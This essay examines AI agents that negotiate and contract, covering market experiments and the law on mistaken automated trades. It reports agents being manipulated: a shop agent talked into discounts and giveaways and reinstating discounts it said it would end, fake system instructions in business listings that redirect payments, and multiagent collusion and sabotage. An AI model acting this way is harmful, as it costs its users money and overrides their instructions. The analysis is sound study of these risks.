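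The company also ran three simulated versions of the market. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5 or a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku got $38 for it from the same buyer.

The participants did not notice the difference. They rated both models' deals almost exactly in the middle of the fairness scale. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each of the two mixed markets, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. A company with a weak agent therefore can't count on its staff to notice, and would have to compare the agent's prices with what other buyers pay.

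Instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. The participants were colleagues who had volunteered and would meet afterwards, so the result might not hold in a more hostile market.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled experiment, in which agents traded books on behalf of employees in six offices. The choice of model again mattered more than the instructions. The agents traded well, but they often lacked information about what their users wanted. After a five-minute chat, an agent's ranking of two books matched its user's 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

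Liang and Xu found that a generally stronger model does not always get the larger share of the profit. When the same model played both sides, the buyer took 70% of the profit on average with Alibaba's models, 50% with Google's and 40% with OpenAI's. Alibaba's strongest model kept only 27% when it sold to the strongest models from Google and OpenAI. A business could therefore choose a highly rated model that bargains badly in the role the business needs.

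The amount each side would lose from delay had an even larger effect. The researchers told both agents these figures, which explained 90% of the variation in the split. This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's result on aggressive instructions. Telling both sides that the buyer is in a hurry changes the bargaining position, which an instruction to be tough leaves as it was because it affects only one agent's manner.

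EDI removed this gap from individual orders because both programs applied the contract price. People still had to negotiate the contract, and a large retailer with skilled buyers had an advantage there too. Restricting AI agents to numbers does not remove the gap. When Liang and Xu removed the written messages and left only the offers, the three companies' models still differed. The change helped buyers with some OpenAI models and sellers with some Google models.

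### The advantage of replying first

A buyer's agent also has to choose between sellers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for restaurants or contractors, asked them questions and received order proposals with items and prices in fixed fields. The agent accepted a proposal by sending a payment that cited the proposal's identifier, much as a commit message cites an offer.

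The researchers measured each customer's benefit as the value of the order minus the price paid. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of its items, and any other order was worth nothing. For example, a customer who wanted a dish with an average price of $11 at a restaurant with live music would gain $12 by paying $10 at a suitable restaurant, but lose $10 by paying that at one without music.

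When the researchers gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total benefit. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. Going from three results to 100 reduced the benefit by 4.3% for GPT-4o, by 44% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and by 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however long the list was.

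The main distortion came from the order in which proposals arrived. Agents chose the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some tests, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first. This bias is harmless if the proposals are equally good, but a seller facing such buyers would gain more by responding faster than by lowering its price.

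Studies from autumn 2026 suggest that the order of options still affects what agents choose. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that shopping agents strongly favour the first option, and warns that any test of their choices has to control for this. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how agents weigh price, quality and brand when booking travel, measures a model's preferences only after confirming that order does not decide its choices.

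EDI buyers could avoid this bias with a request for quotation, because a program could wait for all the replies and sort them by price. Waiting adds some delay, and the program can compare only what the fields contain. An AI agent can use the same procedure, with software that holds back all proposals until a deadline, rejects those that miss a requirement and ranks the rest by total price. The model would then have to judge only the qualities that do not fit in a field.

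### Talking an agent into a discount

Customers can argue a seller's agent into bad deals. In 2025, Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model gave discount codes to employees who pressed for them. After one employee questioned the discounts, it said it would end them, but it brought them back within days. It also gave away a tungsten cube, sold other metal cubes for less than it had paid, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online.

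A second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss. Procedures that made the agent check costs and delivery times before quoting a price were among the most effective changes. The agent could also always see what it had paid for each item.

Adding a second agent as a manager helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled, and the manager approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused. Both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Both also welcomed a proposal to lock in the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives another reason for caution about using agents to supervise agents,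 because experiments with groups of Claude agents produced collusion, sabotage and failures to coordinate.

The shop agent did worst with strangers who wanted to make it fail. When the company let Wall Street Journal journalists test the system in their newsroom, the journalists talked it into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and all its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). The agent had become better at ordinary business but was not nearly as good at refusing people.

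A purchase-order program can't be persuaded to change a price or find a better one itself. With a fixed price list, the journalists would have had to pay for the PlayStation, but the shop would have stocked only items already in the catalogue. The AI agent found suppliers for unusual requests and made a profit on some of them. A sensible compromise is to let the agent suggest any price, while ordinary code blocks sales below cost unless a person approves them.

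### Why a message can act as an instruction

An EDI program gets its instructions from a programmer, separately from the data it processes, so it does not treat the contents of a field as instructions. A language model receives its user's instructions, the conversation so far and the other side's latest message as one sequence of text, and calculates what should come next. Labels in the sequence show who wrote each part, and developers train models to give the user's instructions priority. But nothing in the software guarantees that a model will do so, and text from an outsider can sometimes change what it does, as if the user had written it.

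An agent cannot solve this by ignoring every request from the other side, because a good negotiator will sometimes agree to requests such as "Could you go down to 20 cents?" or "please confirm by noon." The model has to judge which requests serve its user, and a clever message can affect that judgement.

Bansal and colleagues tested how models respond to manipulative text in businesses' descriptions. Some of the text made false claims about awards, happy customers or dangerous competitors, and some imitated instructions from the system. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although the strongest fake instructions had some effect on Gemini. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable. When they read fake instructions, they often sent all their payments to the business that wrote them.

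Manipulation can also extract information. In the competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, the agent that claimed the most value used text that made other agents reveal their bargaining positions. The competition also counted how the other side felt about the negotiation, and the agent did poorly overall because its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 4%. A seller that expects to meet a buyer only once would have less reason to care about such ratings.

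By late 2025, the best models had clearly become better at resisting crude manipulation, but subtler tactics still influence them. *A Cue's Hidden Price* measures this influence by how much more a seller can charge when it adds a marketing cue. If an agent picks a $10.50 box of pencils with a "bestseller" label as often as a $10 box without one, the label is worth 50 cents. The tested agents responded to some cues but not others, and their responses only partly matched those of human shoppers.

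Fixed fields would have stopped the false instructions and the leaks, because a number cannot contain an instruction to a program. They would also have stopped the seller from explaining anything. A seller cannot write "we could go lower if you take delivery in two lots" in a quantity field, and an agent that can act on that sentence has to read free text, including dishonest messages.

### Evidence from supplier negotiations

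Companies have published much less about their own negotiations. Walmart's trial with a scripted chatbot predates current models. Liang and Xu note that Walmart has since used Pactum's language-model agents for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that other software firms manage procurement negotiations for companies such as Boeing and BP. Liang and Xu do not report how much those companies saved or how many of the deals went wrong.

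An agreement rate is a poor measure of how good the agreements are. The weakest models in Liang and Xu's experiment reached a deal 96.8% of the time, but they often accepted contracts that lost money for one side. A better test would be to compare an agent's prices and terms with those that human buyers got from similar suppliers, and to count how many of the agent's deals the company later had to cancel or renegotiate.

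## Who bears the loss when the system makes an unexpected deal?

Any company that lets software make contracts will sooner or later get one it did not want. If the contract is binding, the company bears the loss. If the law releases the company, the other side may be left with goods it made or bought for the deal. EDI users faced this problem too. In an example from the ABA commentary that also suits AI agents, a customer that has never ordered more than 200 pencils orders 200,000.

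At 25 cents a pencil, the mistaken order would cost the school shops $50,000 instead of the usual $50. Whether they have to pay depends partly on how the error happened. For example, a clerk might have typed three extra zeros, or an AI agent might have misread its instructions. It also depends on what the manufacturer knew, or should have known, when it accepted the order.

### Readable but wrong

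Under the ABA agreement, a party that receives a message in "unintelligible or garbled form" must promptly notify the sender, if it can tell who the sender is. If it doesn't, the sender's record of the message prevails. Suppose the shops order 200 pencils and a fault turns the quantity into a string of symbols. If the manufacturer accepts the order without reporting the problem, it cannot later dispute the shops' record that they ordered 200.

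The clause does not cover the order for 200,000, because the manufacturer's computer can read it. The commentary limits the clause to messages that have no usable meaning or lack important data. A readable message falls outside the clause even if the receiver has reason to suspect a mistake. The drafters thought a better remedy was for the companies to adopt a procedure that lets the seller review each order and reject it.

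This works well if a person reads the order, or if a program compares it with the customer's earlier ones. But if acceptance is automatic and the program checks only the customer's account and the stock, it could accept an order for 200,000 pencils in under a second. The shops would then have to rely on the law of mistake, which the drafters deliberately left in place.

### The law of mistake

To escape a contract because of its own mistake, a party in an American court must show that the mistake concerned a basic assumption of the deal and had a serious effect, and that the party did not bear the risk of it. The party must also show either that the other side knew of the mistake or that the result would be unconscionable.

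If a clerk at the shops typed the extra zeros, most of this is easy to show. It is harder to show what the manufacturer had reason to know. The shops' best evidence is the manufacturer's own sales records, which show that this customer buys 200 pencils at a time. The manufacturer might reply that other customers order 200,000 and that a small chain can win a large contract, but that argument would be much more convincing if the order had been for 2,000.

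The shops' case would be even stronger if someone at the manufacturer saw the error and kept quiet. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore website listed a laser printer at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six buyers ordered more than 1,600 of them. The Court of Appeal held that no valid contract existed because the buyers knew the price was wrong.

A party that escapes a contract may still bear some of the loss, because an American court can attach conditions to the relief it gives. If the manufacturer had already printed the shops' logo on 50,000 pencils, the court could require the shops to pay for that work. The shops therefore have good reason to report an error as soon as they find it.

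### Protection for people who mistype

Section 10 of UETA adds two more ways to avoid the effect of a faulty message. One, as worded in the West Virginia Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, applies when two parties have agreed to use a security procedure to detect changes or errors. If only one party follows the procedure, and the other would have detected the problem by following it too, the party that followed it can avoid the message's effect.

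For example, the companies might agree that the manufacturer's system will ask for confirmation of any order more than ten times the usual size. If the system accepts an order for 200,000 pencils without asking, the shops can avoid the order. This rule applies to machines as well as people, so companies can use it to guard against errors by their AI agents. It may not cover an agent that misreads its instructions, because the section covers errors that occur "in a transmission between parties", and the misreading happens before the agent sends anything. But the drafters' comment treats a buyer's typing error as covered, and that also happens before transmission.

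UETA also protects individuals who make an error "in dealing with the electronic agent of another person" (Utah Statutes, 2000). They can avoid the result if the machine gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. They must also notify the other side promptly on discovering it, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and not have benefited from what they received. The D.C. Code (2001) includes UETA's rule that a contract cannot take this protection away.

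Suppose the clerk types 200,000 on the manufacturer's website, and the site places the order without a confirmation page. The clerk can probably undo the order, although UETA gives the right to "the individual" and does not mention the individual's employer. If the site had displayed "200,000 pencils, $50,000" and asked the clerk to confirm, this protection would not apply. Sellers therefore have a reason to add a confirmation page.

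Article 14 of the 2005 UN convention on electronic communications has a similar rule for business contracts between parties in different countries, and it expressly protects the company as well as the person who typed the message. Either can withdraw the part of the message that contains the error if the other side's system gave them no chance to correct it, they report the error as soon as possible, and they have received no material benefit from the goods. Withdrawing the quantity from a pencil order would leave little for the manufacturer to accept.

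Neither rule covers a company whose own machine makes the error. If the shops tell their AI agent to buy 200 pencils and it orders 200,000, no person has mistyped anything, and the faulty machine is on the shops' side. The Future of Privacy Forum reads UETA more broadly, suggesting that people can avoid purchases by their shopping agents if they had no opportunity to correct an error, "even if the user made the error". But the statute's wording requires the error to be the user's own.

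The difference in treatment has some logic, because the shops can require their own agent to get approval for large orders, while a clerk has no way to add a confirmation page to someone else's website. That reasoning is weaker if the shops rent an agent whose settings they cannot change, or if the manufacturer could have caught the error with a simple comparison.

### Article 8 and unexpected actions

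Article 8 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting deals with this gap. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some of those who prepared the law considered it unnecessary and worried that it could interfere with national contract law and established trade practices. Others thought it would be useful in countries whose existing law offered no clear solution.

According to the guide to the Model Law, a business that uses an automated system normally bears the risk of what the system does. Article 8 makes an exception if two things are true:

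- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it.

The other side then cannot rely on the action. For the first condition, a court considers what a reasonable company in the shops' position could have expected at the time, whatever the shops actually expected. It can look at the type of deal, past practice and the information the shops had about their agent. The guide records a suggestion that an action is unexpected if the user would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known about the action from the start. An order for a thousand times the usual quantity easily fits that description.

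The years of small orders help satisfy the second condition. That condition includes what a reasonable person in the same situation ought to have known, so it doesn't matter that nobody at the manufacturer looked at the order. A company therefore cannot avoid the rule by removing people from the process.

Article 8 can also remove a single term. If the manufacturer's agent promised to replace every broken pencil for life, the manufacturer might keep the sale without being bound by the promise. But the article does not give a court a general power to rewrite the deal, so the shops could not use it to turn an order for 200,000 into one for 200.

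The second condition leaves users unprotected when a bad deal looks ordinary. Suppose hidden text on a web page makes the shops' agent buy 200 pencils from a seller the shops would have rejected. If the seller had nothing to do with the text, it sees a normal order and has no reason to suspect anything. The shops could not use article 8 against the seller, and would have to find and sue whoever planted the text.

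The table compares the rules for an order of 200,000 pencils that the manufacturer's computer accepted before any person noticed:

| Rule | A clerk mistypes on the manufacturer's website | The shops' AI agent misreads its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| ABA clause on garbled messages | Does not apply to a website order | No help, because the order is readable |
| American law of mistake | Escape if the manufacturer had reason to know, or if enforcement would be unconscionable | Possibly the same, but the manufacturer can argue that the shops took the risk |
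| UETA, agreed check | Escape if the manufacturer skipped a check that would have caught the error | Probably the same |
| UETA, individual's error | Probable escape if there was no chance to correct the error and the clerk meets the other conditions | No protection |
| Article 14 of the 2005 convention | Withdrawal on similar conditions, if the companies are in different countries | No protection |
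| Article 8 of the Model Law | No protection, because a person made the error | Escape if both conditions are met |

### Trades at 250 times the market price

Most of these rules depend on what someone knew, which is hard to establish when two programs make the deal. The leading case is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). The judges knew of no earlier case in which a party had raised this kind of mistake about a contract made by trading algorithms.

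Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and did about 98% of the market-making on it, continually offering to buy and sell so that customers had someone to trade with. Its program set prices based on prices at other exchanges.

B2C2 was a smaller market-maker on the same exchange. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had written nearly all of its trading program, which normally calculated prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The program could not run without a starting price, so Boonen gave it a fallback for times when there were too few orders. The program would then offer ether, a cryptocurrency, at 10 bitcoin each. The market price in April 2017 was about 0.04 bitcoin.

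The fallback took effect through a series of faults:

1. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed several passwords but forgot to update its pricing program. The program could no longer read outside prices and stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine got no warning because the alert for this fault was off.
2. Over the next six days, customers used up most of the orders that remained.
3. On April 19, the exchange calculated from the few prices left that two customers who had borrowed ether might not be able to repay it. It automatically began buying ether for them at the best price available.
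4. B2C2's program had too few orders to work from, so it used the fallback and offered ether at 10 bitcoin or slightly less.
5. The exchange matched these offers with the two customers' purchases.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when the market price would have brought it about 12. Pulsar, one of the two customers on the other side of the trades, had only about 13.5 bitcoin, but the exchange, Quoine, spent about 3,000 on its behalf. The trial judgment, the Singapore International Commercial Court's *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2019), describes seven trades at about 250 times the going rate, while the majority on appeal counted 13 trades.

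The next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades and took back the bitcoin. But under its terms, filled orders were "irreversible", so B2C2 sued. The trial judge ruled that Quoine had broken its contract, and the Court of Appeal agreed by four to one.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine argued that the trades were invalid because the two customers had made a mistake. The majority first considered whether the mistake concerned a term of the contract, such as the price, as the law in Singapore and England generally requires. The majority cited an English case in which a company settled a claim for too little because it had the wrong date for a ship's unloading. The other side noticed and said nothing, but the settlement was still binding because the date was not one of its terms.

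The majority thought the two customers were in a similar position. Both programs had traded at the prices they were supposed to produce. The customers' real mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail.

The majority then considered whether B2C2 had known of the mistake, in case that first conclusion was wrong. B2C2's program was deterministic and did only what its programmer had set it to do, so the majority looked at Boonen's state of mind. It asked whether he had set the fallback price when he knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake.

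The answer to both questions was no. Boonen had chosen the fallback mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had not thought about customers with loans, and he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events" to predict the trades.

The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge's similar approach. They pointed out that if nobody knows a contract is forming, nobody can know that the other side is mistaken, so a company could protect itself from the law of mistake by automating its trades. They also thought it unrealistic to expect a programmer to know in advance about a mistake.

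The majority replied that a programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake, not the details. It also counted anything the programmer or the person running the program learned before the contract formed. If Boonen had discovered the fault on April 18 and left his program running to profit from it, B2C2 could have lost the case.

### What a reasonable trader would have seen

Lord Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He agreed that the mistake was not about a term, but thought that equity, a more flexible part of the law, could still correct it. He would have asked what any reasonable trader would have thought on seeing the trades and the state of the market. Boonen's email showed what such a trader would have thought, because he had recognised a breakdown as soon as he looked.

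Lord Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he did not believe that traders had agreed to accept whatever a malfunctioning system did. He objected that the majority's test ignored what happened on the night. Under that test, B2C2 could keep its profit as long as Boonen had once imagined an innocent trade at 10 bitcoin was possible, even though everyone could see that this trade was not innocent.

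The majority considered it "wholly artificial" to imagine what the parties would have agreed if they had met on a trading floor. The parties had chosen to trade through programs and had not bargained for a right to review the results. The majority's approach makes outcomes more predictable, which matters because programs can act on a trade within seconds. Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges. Lord Mance answered that a court using equity can refuse to undo a deal if doing so would harm innocent third parties.

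The two approaches could easily give different results for the pencils. Suppose a programmer at the manufacturer wrote a rule five years ago to accept any order from an approved customer if there is enough stock. The programmer knew that some customers buy 200,000 pencils, so an order of that size would not always be a mistake. The contract would probably stand under the majority's test. Lord Mance would consider this customer's history, and the shops would have a good chance of escaping the contract.

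### When nobody wrote the rule

The majority could trace the price of 10 bitcoin to one line in a program and one person who had chosen it. Suppose the manufacturer replaces its old order program with an AI agent and tells it to "accept profitable orders from approved customers". The agent accepts the order for 200,000 pencils, though on another day it might have asked the shops to confirm the order first.

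It is not clear whose knowledge would count. The engineers who trained the model never thought about pencil orders. A software company built the agent, and a sales manager at the manufacturer wrote the one-sentence instruction. After the trial ruling, the law firm Kingsley Napley noted that even with ordinary software, the right person could be much harder to identify if a team had written the program. The firm added that the case might have been much harder to resolve if nobody had set B2C2's price limits in advance.

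These people would rarely know about the error, so if a court looked to what each of them knew, nearly every acceptance by an AI agent would be safe from the law of mistake. Low and Mik warned about this result. The trial judge in *Quoine* expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be "said to have a mind of its own".

The majority's other reason also becomes less certain. The majority held the traders to what their programs did, "at least as long as" the programs stayed within their programmed parameters. A language model has instructions, but few parameters in that sense. If the shops' agent orders 200,000 pencils after being told to buy 200, the manufacturer could say that the shops merely assumed their agent would work, as Quoine's customers assumed the exchange would work. The shops could reply that their agent did not follow its instructions, whereas B2C2's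 program did what its author intended.

*Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* treats non-deterministic systems that run without human involvement as a separate problem for the law of mistake in Singapore. Courts could look to at least three things in place of the programmer's knowledge.

A court could look at what the company that deployed the agent knew. This is the smallest change, since the majority already counted the knowledge of "the person running the algorithm". It would cover a seller that told its agent to accept obvious errors quickly, or that noticed its agent was exploiting them and did nothing. UNCITRAL's working group considered a similar rule, under which a system's design and the circumstances of its use could show the user's state of mind. It left the rule out because legal requirements and situations vary widely, and preferred to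 let judges decide which factors matter.

The main objection to such a test is that it rewards companies for not monitoring their agents. A manufacturer that never reads its agent's orders knows less than one that checks them every hour. Courts can treat deliberately ignoring the obvious as knowledge, but mere inattention may not qualify.

Lord Mance's reasonable trader solves that problem because the court does not need to find anyone who knew. It also works for a simple script, a language model or a person. But a judge who knows that the order was a mistake may think the mistake was more obvious than it was at the time. Some strange orders are genuine, and a seller needs to be able to rely on them. A court would also have to decide which facts the reasonable trader would know. It seems fair to include the manufacturer's own sales records, but not the shops' private instructions to their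 agent.

A third possibility is to use the system's record, such as written reasoning in which the manufacturer's agent flagged the quantity as a probable error. Such reasoning is unreliable, and it would also be odd to say that a program has no will of its own and then treat its notes as its user's beliefs.

The record is more useful for establishing what information the system had. If the log shows that the agent looked up the shops' earlier orders before accepting, the manufacturer can hardly argue that the history was unavailable. A court could then ask what a reasonable trader would have concluded from that information, without having to decide what a model "knew". This approach fits article 8, which covers what the other side should have known. Article 8 would probably have led to Lord Mance's result in *Quoine*, unless the court treated the clause on irreversible orders as an agreement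 to exclude the article.

### Do frequent errors become expected errors?

Most users have heard that AI agents make mistakes, and agents have accepted money-losing deals in experiments. The manufacturer could argue that the shops should therefore have expected something like the order for 200,000 pencils, and so cannot meet the first condition of article 8. If courts accepted that argument, the article would give the least protection to users of unreliable agents, who need it most.

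The guide supports a narrower reading, under which a court has to consider what the user could have expected of the particular action when the system carried it out. The shops may expect their agent to get a quantity wrong occasionally without expecting it to multiply an order by a thousand.

A provider's general warning that its agent "can make mistakes" should not decide the question either. The guide says that information about a system's design and operation may be relevant, but cautions that users may not understand it well enough for it to be decisive. But if the provider specifically warned the shops that the agent sometimes confuses single pencils with boxes of 1,000, and the shops let it keep ordering without a limit, they would have trouble calling the error unexpected.

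American law could lead to a similar result. A party bears the risk of a mistake if it knew that its information was limited but treated it as sufficient. The manufacturer could argue that the shops did this when they let an agent order pencils without checking its work. The argument is stronger if the shops had seen the same error before.

Companies may avoid testing their agents so as not to learn about faults. Courts could discourage this by asking what a reasonable user would have found out, which would count against a company that did no testing. A company that tested its agent, found a fault and added a spending limit should be in a better position than one that ignored the fault or one that never tested.

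Wider knowledge of AI errors also makes it easier for the shops to meet the second condition of article 8, because a manufacturer that knows agents sometimes add zeros has more reason to question an order for 200,000 pencils. This is unlikely to help the shops with small errors. If the agent orders 240 pencils instead of 200, the shops could have expected an error of that size and the manufacturer could not have spotted it, so the shops will have to keep the extra 40. An order for 2,000 is more difficult, because it is large enough to hurt the shops but could be genuine.

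### Agreeing on what to do about errors

Trading partners can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance which deals they will reverse. Article 8 applies only if the parties have not agreed otherwise, and UNCITRAL's guide mentions trading platforms that reverse erroneous transactions under their own rules.

Quoine had tried to do this with a risk statement on its website, which warned that it might cancel a trade based on an "aberrant value". The Court of Appeal held that the warning was not part of the contract because Quoine had not given users sufficient notice of it, so the company could not rely on an otherwise sensible rule.

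The shops and the manufacturer could put a better rule in their signed agreement. For example, an order more than ten times as large as any in the past year would bind neither company until a named person at the shops confirmed it. If the manufacturer's system accepted such an order without confirmation, the shops could also rely on UETA's rule on agreed checks. For smaller errors, the companies could allow cancellation within one business day if the goods had not shipped.

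A right to cancel needs clear limits. If the price of pencils fell overnight, the shops might claim that a correct order had been an error and buy elsewhere. A numerical threshold is harder to abuse than a general right to cancel "mistaken" orders, though it will miss some real mistakes. The companies could also charge the party that cancels a small fee to cover the other's costs.

### Claims against the provider

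If the contract stands, the shops may want the company that supplied their agent to pay for the loss. The Model Law leaves such claims to other law, so the shops might argue that the company broke its contract with them or was careless.

The provider's terms are likely to be the first obstacle to recovering a loss from the provider. The Future of Privacy Forum lists disclaimers of responsibility among the ways providers manage their risk, but notes that a court may refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on the user. Courts can strike down a term as unconscionable, but they are generally less willing to do so for a business than for a consumer. American courts also often refuse to let one company sue another for negligence over a purely financial loss if a contract governs their relationship.

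Even without a disclaimer, the shops would have to show that the provider did something wrong. That is difficult if the provider only promised an agent that usually works, because a single bad order is consistent with that promise. The shops may also be unable to reproduce the error, and the provider could argue that the shops' wording was unclear.

The shops would have a much better claim if the provider had promised a specific safeguard. Suppose the subscription contract says that ordinary software will block any order above $500. If an order for $50,000 gets through, the shops can show that the provider broke its promise, and nobody has to explain why the model chose that quantity. A business choosing an agent should therefore value an enforceable spending cap above a general assurance of accuracy.

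The shops may also have trouble getting evidence, because the provider may hold the agent's logs. UNCITRAL's guide notes that information about a third party's system can be unavailable or protected from disclosure. The shops should secure a right to the logs in the subscription contract, before a dispute arises.

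## What protects strangers and consumers who have no prior agreement?

The rules that trading partners wrote work only if both sides sign before they trade. A shopper who sends an AI agent to find a cheap coat has signed nothing with most of the shops it might visit. The model EDI agreements give little direct guidance, because the ABA's agreement excluded consumers and UNCITRAL's secretariat warned in 1991 that a contract could not govern dealings with outsiders. Strangers rely on general statutes, the rules of the platform they trade on and, if one of them is a consumer, consumer law.

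### From signed agreements to general law

Legislatures began by writing the most basic clauses of EDI agreements into law. In 1990, an EDI user wanted a signed promise that its partner would not challenge a contract for being electronic. UETA now prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because it is electronic, even if the parties have never dealt with each other. Both sides must still have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer this from their conduct, such as when someone orders a coat on a website.

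UN texts developed in the same direction. In a May 2026 note, UNCITRAL's secretariat explains that the 2005 convention updated several provisions of the 1996 Model Law as attention moved from EDI to the internet. By mid-2024 the convention was in force in only 18 countries, but more than 30 had put its main rules into their own law.

These statutes let strangers make contracts electronically, but they did not supply some terms that a partner agreement would set, such as the time allowed for a reply or the court that would hear a dispute.

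### A lighter agreement for open trade

UN/CEFACT's *Electronic Commerce Agreement* (2000), also called Recommendation 31, tried to fill that gap. It covers companies that trade by website, email, EDI or a mixture of them. Companies that used only EDI were to keep their older agreement. The new one works in four steps:

1. One company sends or publishes an Instrument of Offer. This document identifies the company, lists the types of message it will exchange by each method, and sets rules on receipt, errors, acceptance and the governing law.
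2. The other company has 24 hours to return an Instrument of Acceptance, unless the first company chose a different limit. It can accept fewer methods of communication than the first company offered. If it wants other changes, it sends back an Instrument of Offer of its own.
3. The exchange creates a framework agreement without a signature. Neither company has to buy or sell anything.
4. Later messages mention the agreement by name or code to bring themselves under it. Each purchase still needs its own offer and an unconditional acceptance.

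The agreement can cover a single purchase, and many of its clauses have a default that applies if the companies do not choose. It therefore requires much less of two strangers than the ABA's appendix or the gas industry's worksheets do.

The design would suit AI agents because the school shops' agent and an unfamiliar manufacturer's agent could exchange the two instruments in seconds, before discussing pencils, and settle which reply creates a contract. But the instruments also specify a governing law and a court or arbitrator, so each company should decide beforehand which versions its agent may accept.

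It is unclear how many companies ever used Recommendation 31. A company that opened an online shop could instead publish its own terms and require every customer to accept them. The recommendation contained no consumer protection, and UN/CEFACT warned businesses that the law of the consumer's own country would usually apply whatever the agreement said.

### Platform rules as a framework agreement

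Many strangers now trade under a platform's rules. UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law on Automated Contracting treats these rules as a framework for automated transactions, much like an EDI agreement, if both parties have assented to them. The rules can cover attribution, liability and disclosure of information. Under article 7, a marketplace could provide that anything an agent does while logged in to a customer's account counts as the customer's act, and that rule would displace the general rule on attribution.

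A platform's rules can do the same legal work as a partner agreement, but they come about very differently:

| | Negotiated partner agreement | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | The two companies, often from a neutral model | The platform |
| Who can change them | Both companies together | The platform, usually after giving notice |
| How a party accepts | A person signs | A user clicks a button, or just keeps using the site |
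| How a party leaves | It gives notice and can still trade by other means | It closes its account and loses access to everyone on the platform |

The platform also has its own interests, since it may earn a fee on each sale, sell advertising or compete with the sellers who use it. The ABA's drafters wrote for both buyers and sellers, but the platform writes its terms knowing which side of the contract it will be on.

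Letting a platform change its rules alone is a large departure from earlier practice. Under Recommendation 31, a company must ask its partner before changing software in a way that could affect communications, and the change takes effect only when the partner accepts. A large platform could hardly get permission from every user before each update, so some power to act alone is unavoidable.

The law limits that power in some cases. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone customer had not accepted new terms that the company posted on its website without telling him. A 2019 EU regulation generally gives businesses that sell through a platform at least 15 days' notice of new terms, although in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing it. EU law also releases consumers from unfair terms that they had no chance to negotiate.

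### Has the agent's user assented?

American courts usually enforce a website's terms if the site gave reasonably conspicuous notice of them and the user clearly showed agreement. Both tests assume a person looking at a screen. The size and colour of a link affect whether a hurried shopper notices it, but an AI agent may read the page's underlying text, where a link in tiny grey type is as easy to find as the price.

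An older case about automated software, *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), gives a partial answer. Verio's software searched Register.com's database every day for the contact details of people who had just registered a website address. Register.com showed its terms only after each search, so Verio argued that it had never agreed to them. A federal appeals court rejected this argument because Verio kept collecting the data after it had learned of the terms.

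People at Verio knew what the terms said, but when an AI agent visits a shop once, its user may not know that the shop has terms, or even that the agent went there. A court could still treat the agent's click as the user's assent, because the user sent the agent to shop and the shop has no other way of presenting its terms. Someone who asks for the cheapest coat could then enter a dozen contracts during the search, some with clauses that waive the right to sue.

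English law suggests a compromise. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, the company could not rely on a clause excluding liability for injuries because it had not done enough to draw attention to such an unusual term. Courts could similarly let an agent accept ordinary terms for its user but require a shop to bring unusual ones to a person's attention.

The other party's assent matters too. A seller on a marketplace accepted the rules when it opened its account, but an outside buyer's agent may not have one. In that case the two sides have no agreed procedure, and article 7 attributes the agent's actions to whoever used it. UNCITRAL may eventually write rules for platforms themselves. Its secretariat lists platforms among possible subjects for future texts, and Spain and the United Arab Emirates have jointly proposed such work.

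### Can a shop turn an agent away?

A platform can also use its rules to keep agents out. Amazon's terms prohibit "any use of data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025). Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser, Comet, with an assistant that can shop through a user's Amazon account. In late 2024, Amazon reportedly asked the company to stop such purchases. Perplexity agreed but later started again.

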